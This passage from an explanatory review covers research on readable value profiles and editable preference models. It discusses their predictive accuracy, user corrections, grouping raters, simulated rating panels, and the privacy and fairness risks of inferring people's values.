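In Sorensen and colleagues' experiments, information about people's politics helped the decoder a good deal with an opinion survey but hardly at all with hate-speech ratings. A profile that mainly records somebody's politics could likewise help with one task and not another. This evidence is indirect, because the two datasets have different raters and a political label is much cruder than a profile.

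### The missing experiment

A direct test would have the same people complete two very different tasks. For example, they might rate chatbot replies for toxicity, and either divide money between charities or decide how a manager should treat an employee. An encoder would write each person's profile from their toxicity ratings, without knowing the other task. A decoder would then predict each person's answers in the other task from one of several inputs.

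| What the decoder receives | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | Shows how well the average answer predicts |
| Ruth's profile from her toxicity ratings | Tests transfer through a profile |
| The same toxicity ratings, unsummarised | Tests whether the profile helps more than the examples |
| Another person's profile from toxicity ratings | Tests whether the benefit depends on its being Ruth's profile |
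| Ruth's profile from her answers in the second task | Shows what a profile can achieve without a change of task |

Call the toxicity task *A* and the other task *B*. The share of a profile's usable information that survives the change would be

*I*(*V*_A → *Y*_B | *X*_B) / *I*(*V*_B → *Y*_B | *X*_B)

where *V*_A and *V*_B are profiles of the same person from the two tasks, and *X*_B and *Y*_B are the items and answers in task *B*. A share near 1 would mean that it hardly matters which task a profile comes from. Both profiles should rest on the same number of judgements, and the decoder with raw examples should receive every rating that the encoder read, which was not always so in Sorensen and colleagues' experiments.

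The test would be worth running with two decoders, one untrained and one trained on data from other people who had done both tasks. The untrained decoder would have to rely on the meaning of the profile. The trained one could also learn patterns that nobody had put into words, for example that strict toxicity raters tend to favour certain charities. Raw examples might do well with the trained decoder, as they usually have. A profile has its best chance with the untrained one, because "Objects to remarks that belittle people" is obviously relevant to how a manager should behave and a list of toxicity ratings isn't.

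Some participants should also repeat part of each task a few weeks later, to measure how consistent they are. Suppose Ruth is consistent within each task, but her ratings in one, whether summarised or not, predict her judgements in the other no better than a stranger's profile does. Then her judgements in the two tasks depend on different things, and a better encoder would not help.

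## What do readable profiles make possible, and what risks do they bring?

Raw examples usually predict a person's judgements better than a value profile does, but Ruth can read her profile, object to a line and change it. Researchers can also group people by profile, or use many profiles to simulate a panel of raters. These uses depend on the decoder interpreting the words in roughly their ordinary sense. They also require a written description of Ruth's values, which she may never have asked for.

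### Do the predictions follow the words?

Sorensen and colleagues tested whether a reader could tell which of two profiles had led to which prediction. For each item, they ran the decoder with 100 profiles and picked the two whose predictions differed most. They then gave Gemini the item, the two profiles and the two sets of predicted probabilities, and asked it to match each profile to its probabilities.

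One item asks whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine. The decoder gave "moral" 92% with a profile that expresses a strong belief in individual liberty, and "immoral" 94% with one that puts the collective good above individual needs. Most readers would guess which profile led to which answer.

To find the two most different predictions, Sorensen and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two predictions *P* and *Q* whose average is *M*, it is

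JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

It is 0 when the predictions are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, when they do not overlap. For the vaccine item it is about 0.55.

| Dataset | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Hate speech | 96.3% |
| DICES | 95.5% |
| OpinionQA | 94.8% |
| ValuePrism | 91.7% |
| Habermas-Likert | 89.8% |
| PRISM | 80.0% |

(Guessing would give 50%.)

When two profiles lead to very different predictions, the predictions nearly always differ in the direction the profiles' wording suggests. This pattern is weakest on PRISM, probably because the decoder had learned so little about those users that even its most different predictions were partly noise.

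This test doesn't use the raters' real answers. Gemini would score just as well if Ruth's and Owen's profiles were swapped, so a high score is no evidence that a profile describes the person accurately. Nor does it show that people would match the profiles as well as Gemini did. A Gemini model also wrote the profiles, and two related models may agree on the meaning of a phrase like "narrow definition of toxicity" when a human reader would understand it differently. Sorensen and colleagues leave it to future work to ask people how well their profiles represent them.

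Ruth can't be sure that deleting one of the four lines will change the predictions as she expects, because Gemini judged only the most extreme of the 4,950 possible pairs for each item.

### Putting a model's inferences into sentences

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people correct what a model had inferred from their own choices. Unlike a value profile, each profile in this study is a set of ten weights on named dimensions, which are the same for everybody, and a formula makes the predictions instead of a language model. The results are still useful here because the participants were judging descriptions of themselves.

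The method addresses a problem that any preference model has, which is telling why a person chose one option over another. A language model can represent an option, such as a film or a course of action, as a list of 4,096 numbers. Two options differ on nearly all of them, so a single choice between them could have thousands of explanations. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the small classes mattered and the names' alphabetical order did not, but nothing in a standard preference model favours one explanation over the other.

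Their method uses a language model's knowledge of people to narrow the possibilities:

- It takes 100 pairs of options, some similar and some very different, and asks the model for five reasons to choose each option.
- It merges the reasons into common themes and condenses these into ten dimensions, each with a name and a description of its low and high ends.
- For each dimension, it asks the model which of two options has more of that quality. It asks twice, with the order reversed, and keeps only consistent verdicts. Many such comparisons give every option a score.
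- It finds the direction in the space of 4,096 numbers that best reproduces these scores.

For moral dilemmas, the ten dimensions include moral integrity, social harmony, tradition, efficiency and privacy. For films, they include emotional depth, action and humour.

A person's profile is then a weight *θ*ₖ for each dimension *k*. If *u*ₖ is how much more of that quality option *a* has than option *b*, the model predicts

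*P*(*a* over *b*) = σ(*θ*₁*u*₁ + … + *θ*₁₀*u*₁₀)

where σ again turns any number into a probability.

After each choice, the interface shows three sentences about the dimensions on which the two options differ most. Suppose Ruth decides that it is better to point out a colleague's mistake in private than at a team meeting. The interface might tell her, "You prioritize privacy." For dilemmas, the verb comes from a scale of five: downplay, underweight, are neutral about, value and prioritize. The verb is stronger when the difference between the options is larger.

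The experiments tested two ways of correcting these sentences. Some participants could only affirm or remove a sentence, while others could choose any of the five levels. For each dimension, the method averages the resulting values over all the choices where that dimension appeared, counting a removed sentence as zero.

For example, the five levels could be scored from −2 to +2, though the real values come from the spread of the data. If privacy comes up three times and the model proposes "prioritize" twice and "value" once, the average is 1.67. If Ruth removes the first sentence, the average falls to 1. If she can instead change it to "downplay", the average falls to 0.33. Removing a sentence can cancel a wrong inference but can't express the opposite preference.

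The averages *θ̄* then influence the weights, which the method chooses to minimise

−Σ ln *P*(choice) + (*λ*/2) ‖*θ*‖² + (*μ*/2) ‖*θ* − *θ̄*‖²

The first term fits the weights to the person's choices, and the second keeps the weights small. The third pulls the weights towards the person's own answers, with a strength set by *μ*. If *μ* is 0, the method uses only the choices.

Ruth may have chosen the private talk because she doesn't want to humiliate her colleague. None of the ten dimensions covers this directly, and she can't add one. The dimensions for dilemmas and films account for only about 15% of the variation between options, and the fifteen for chatbot replies account for 6%. Ruth can write whatever she likes in a value profile, but it is then harder to predict how the decoder will use her words.

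### What the corrections changed

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. Each participant made 20 choices, then compared two summaries of their preferences and rated two predictions of what they would choose. Each of two models produced one summary and one prediction.

A third of the participants made choices without seeing any sentences. For them, the table shows the advantage of a model using the ten named dimensions over one using ten random directions. For everyone else, it shows the advantage of a model that used their answers to the sentences over one that used only their choices.

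| Comparison | Accuracy, in points | Preference for its summary | Rating of its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Moral dilemmas** | | | |
| Named dimensions or random directions | +8.1 | – | +1.46 |
| With "affirm or remove" answers or without | +4.5 | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| With "choose a level" answers or without | +2.3 | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| **Films** | | | |
| Named dimensions or random directions | +6.8 | – | +2.17 |
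| With "affirm or remove" answers or without | −0.7 | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| With "choose a level" answers or without | +2.6 | +1.37 | +0.52 |

(Accuracy is for choices left out when fitting the weights. Preferences for summaries are on a six-point scale with positive and negative ends. All the differences are statistically significant except the −0.7.)

The named dimensions made the largest difference, and they work without any editing. They also predicted choices at least as well as an unreadable description of the same size, made up of the ten directions that capture the most variation between options. This comparison differs from the one between value profiles and raw examples, because both descriptions here had already compressed the options to ten numbers.

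The gains from people's answers are smaller. An improvement of 4.5 points means a little under one more correct prediction in 20, and 2.3 points means about one more in 40. The answers helped most when the model had only a few choices to learn from, and helped less as the number of choices grew, so editing may be most valuable for new users.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from corrections. When a participant accepts a sentence, the model's own suggestion goes into *θ̄*, while the comparison model has no *θ̄*. Even a participant who clicked "affirm" every time would have changed the weights. Comparing the edited answers with the unedited suggestions would separate the effect of the corrections from that of the suggestions.

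In both experiments, participants preferred the summaries that used their answers, even where those answers did not improve accuracy. This was clearest in the group who could affirm or remove sentences about films. They preferred the resulting summaries by more than a point, although their answers did not measurably improve prediction.

The mismatch is larger than the table suggests. Participants saw summaries made with the original settings, which gave their answers more weight, but Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated the accuracy figures with settings they tuned afterwards. With the original settings, accuracy on films improved by only 0.1 points in one group and 0.5 in the other, and neither gain was significant. On dilemmas, the gains were 1.8 and 1.1 points, and only the first was significant.

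One possible reason is that people recognised in the summary what they had told the model a few minutes earlier. They may also have been right about themselves in ways that 20 choices couldn't reveal. Either way, a person's approval of a profile doesn't show that it predicts well, so developers should measure approval and predictive accuracy separately.

### Sorting people into groups

A readable profile can also describe more than one person. Sorensen and colleagues developed a method that sorts raters into groups, each with a single profile. They did this to find the main patterns of disagreement, to avoid personalising too much, and to ease worries about inferring a separate profile for each individual.

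The method starts with 100 randomly chosen candidate profiles. The decoder uses each candidate to predict the answer to every item. For each rater, the method then adds up each candidate's losses on that rater's known answers to measure how well the candidate would describe the rater. The following totals, in nats, are for Ruth, Owen and a third fictional rater, Nadia.

| Rater | Profile A: objects to belittling remarks | Profile B: judges by the speaker's intent | Profile C: objects to unfounded claims |
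|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1.5 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Owen | 4.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Nadia | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2.0 |

Suppose there is room for two groups. Every rater joins the group whose profile gives them the lower loss, and the method looks for the pair of profiles with the lowest total:

- A and B: 1.5 + 1.0 + 3.0 = 5.5
- A and C: 1.5 + 3.5 + 2.0 = 7.0
- B and C: 3.0 + 1.0 + 2.0 = 6.0

Profiles A and B win. Nadia joins Ruth's group, although profile C describes her better than either of the two that remain.

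Trying every pair is easy with three candidates, but there are about 186 billion ways to choose eight profiles out of 100, so the method changes one profile at a time. If it starts with A and C, it first keeps C and replaces A with the best alternative, B, which lowers the total from 7.0 to 6.0. It then keeps B and replaces C with A, which lowers the total to 5.5. No further swap lowers the total, so it stops. On a larger problem, it could stop at a set that no single swap improves, even though a better set exists.

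Finally, Sorensen and colleagues train a decoder on the group profiles. They place each new rater in the group that best fits some of that rater's ratings, then test the decoder on these new raters. Here too, raters don't need to have judged any of the same items.

The next table shows how much of the examples' usable information the group profiles preserved.

| Dataset | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups | Own profile |
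|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| OpinionQA | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| Hate speech | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| ValuePrism | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

(The preprint's text gives 51% for OpinionQA with two groups, but its table of results gives 56%, which agrees with the underlying losses.)

On DICES and OpinionQA, sorting raters into a few groups captures much of how they differ. Grouping works less well on the hate-speech ratings and hardly works on ValuePrism. Sorensen and colleagues can't tell whether the method failed to find the best groups in those two datasets or whether the people in them differ in more ways. The second explanation seems likely for ValuePrism, since eight profiles can't cover 4,500 different values, rights and duties.

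On DICES, predictions of raters' judgements were, if anything, better with one of eight shared profiles than with the rater's own, though the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly. This may be because the encoder writes Ruth's own profile in one attempt and never checks it against her ratings, whereas the grouping method tests candidate profiles on those ratings and keeps the one that fits best. Individual profiles might also improve if the encoder wrote several for Ruth and the one that best fit her ratings were kept. The cap of 16 raw examples on DICES probably inflates the 93%, as it does the 71%.

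The decoder could predict a group's answers well even if the group's description is inaccurate. With only two or eight texts to learn from, it could treat each text as a label for its group and learn how that group tends to answer. Replacing the profiles with labels such as "Group 1" and "Group 2" before training would show how much the wording contributes.

The groups still predicted ratings better than any single demographic trait did. On DICES, two groups provided 0.064 nats of usable information, compared with 0.002 for the rater's country. On OpinionQA, four groups provided 0.109 nats, compared with 0.091 for political ideology. One of the OpinionQA groups consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although survey answers were the encoder's only information about anyone's politics. But on DICES, the groups cut across every demographic category.

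### What the group descriptions say

The two DICES groups differ mainly in how sensitive they are to toxicity. One description begins with a high tolerance for offensive language and behaviour, and the other with a strong reaction to overt negativity or hate speech. But both mention putting intent before impact, so that can't be what separates the groups. A reader would have to work out which lines explain the disagreement.

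Each group's description is also chosen from profiles that an encoder wrote about individual raters, so it doesn't summarise the group. One DICES description includes "Inconsistency in application of criteria", which may have been true of the original rater but could be quite unfair to the rest of the group.

For hate speech, OpinionQA, Habermas-Likert and PRISM, the preprint's appendix repeats the DICES descriptions word for word, and it has none for ValuePrism. The repetition is probably a copying error, because the main text quotes different phrases for three of these datasets, such as "Profanity tolerance" for hate speech and "Economically Conservative, but Populist on Trade" for OpinionQA. Readers can check how well the groups in these datasets predict, but they can't see the full descriptions.

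### Simulating a panel of raters

With many profiles and a trained decoder, researchers can estimate how a panel of people would rate an item that nobody has rated. Sorensen and colleagues used this method to predict which items people would disagree about. For each item, they took 100 profiles that the encoder had written without reading any ratings of that item, and calculated how likely two raters simulated from these profiles were to agree.

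For two profiles *v* and *w*, the probability of agreement on an item *x* is

Σ *P*(*y* | *x*, *v*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *w*)

with the sum taken over all permitted answers *y*. If the decoder gives "toxic" 80% for Ruth and 10% for Owen, they agree with a probability of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 26%. Two people with Ruth's profile would agree 68% of the time.

The simulated and real agreement rates were positively correlated on all three datasets tested. The correlation was clear for hate speech and ValuePrism but not statistically significant for Habermas-Likert. On each dataset, the simulation explained less than 20% of the item-to-item variation in real agreement, which corresponds to a correlation below 0.45.

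Part of the problem is that the real agreement rates are imprecise, because most items had only about five raters. If five people choose between two labels, they can split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the share of pairs who agree must be 100%, 60% or 40%. Suppose 40% of all raters would call the bus joke toxic. Two random raters would then agree 52% of the time, but a sample of five would be unanimous in about one case out of eleven. Even a perfect simulation would fail to predict this chance variation. Nobody has worked out how much of the missing 80% it explains, so the low figure can't establish whether the simulation is good or bad.

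The danger is that somebody replaces the real panel with the simulated one because it is cheaper. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that simulated ratings may misrepresent people, and they describe the simulation as "not yet a high precision tool". It would be safer to use the simulation to pick out items that are likely to divide people, then have real raters judge those. A mistake would then waste some of the raters' time, but it wouldn't attribute judgements to people who hadn't made them. Divisive items that the simulation missed would still go unnoticed unless real raters also judged a random sample.

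### Values that people did not choose to reveal

Ruth agreed to rate chatbot replies, but she may not want anyone to have a written account of her beliefs. The encoder's instructions make this worse because they require an exhaustive list and allow speculation. One profile in the hate-speech data includes "Possibly politically left-leaning", though the encoder received only the person's ratings of comments.

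That guess may well be wrong. On the same dataset, knowing a rater's real political affiliation improved the decoder's predictions by only 0.001 nats, which suggests that the ratings reveal little about politics. An employer or government reading the profile could not tell a speculative entry from a well-supported one, and either kind could do harm.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest that people could create their own profiles, for example through an interview, and choose what to include. This would give people much more control, but it isn't clear how well such profiles would predict their judgements. In the PRISM dataset, users' descriptions of themselves reduced the decoder's loss by 0.006 nats, compared with 0.020 for profiles written by Gemini. This hints that self-written profiles may predict less well, but the PRISM results are too erratic to settle the question, and the users hadn't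 been asked to write their descriptions for this purpose.

Group profiles offer weaker protection. They contain less detail about any individual, but a system still has to process Ruth's ratings to find her group. Membership can also be revealing, since anyone who knew a conservative respondent's OpinionQA group could often guess that person's politics.

### Descriptions that are wrong

The encoder has to guess at a person's reasons, and several sets of values can fit the same ratings. Words like "may" and "possible" mark this uncertainty in the profile, but they are easily lost when someone repeats or summarises it. Every system that uses the resulting text could then treat Ruth's harshness towards careless claims as a fact about her.

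The obvious remedy is to let her edit the profile, but this only works if she knows it exists and has a reason to read it. What counts as a correct profile also depends on its purpose. Suppose her ratings suggest that she is more forgiving of insults aimed at politicians than at anyone else. She might read this in her profile, decide that it is unfair, and delete it. The deletion could make the profile worse for predicting her next rating but better for helping an assistant act as she would wish.

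Sorensen and colleagues compare this process to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's idea that people should adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. The ratings are the judgements, and the profile describes principles that might explain them. Ruth may correct the principles or find that she no longer agrees with some of her ratings. The profile is then useful to her even if she never gives it to a model.

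They also argue that it may be fairer to represent people by their values than by demographic traits, because people can choose their values but not where they were born. This argument supports profiles that a person has read and accepted, but not ones that an encoder wrote without their knowledge, because the person didn't choose those descriptions.

### People whom a profile doesn't suit

Sorensen and colleagues expect value profiles to work less well for people whose values are hard to put into words or rarely appear in a language model's training data. They tested only profiles in English, so it is unknown how well the method would work for concepts that English lacks a good word for.

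Editing also won't help somebody who can't find the right words, and grouping people may make matters worse. Nadia got Ruth's profile because there was no room for a third profile. In a real dataset, a minority with an unusual outlook could lose its profile in the same way, because a profile for a more common outlook usually lowers the total loss more.

The losses used for grouping could at least help identify these people. Sorensen and colleagues propose measuring how well the best available profile predicts each rater's answers. If that profile predicts them poorly, a developer could go back to the person's raw examples or ask them directly. But a high loss may mean either that no profile describes the person's values or that they rated carelessly, and a system built to treat high losses as carelessness would discard the people it represents worst.

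Developers also need to check whether such failures are concentrated in particular communities. This is one reason to keep collecting demographic information with raters' consent, even where it hardly improves predictions. Without it, a high average accuracy could hide poor performance for, say, older people or recent immigrants.
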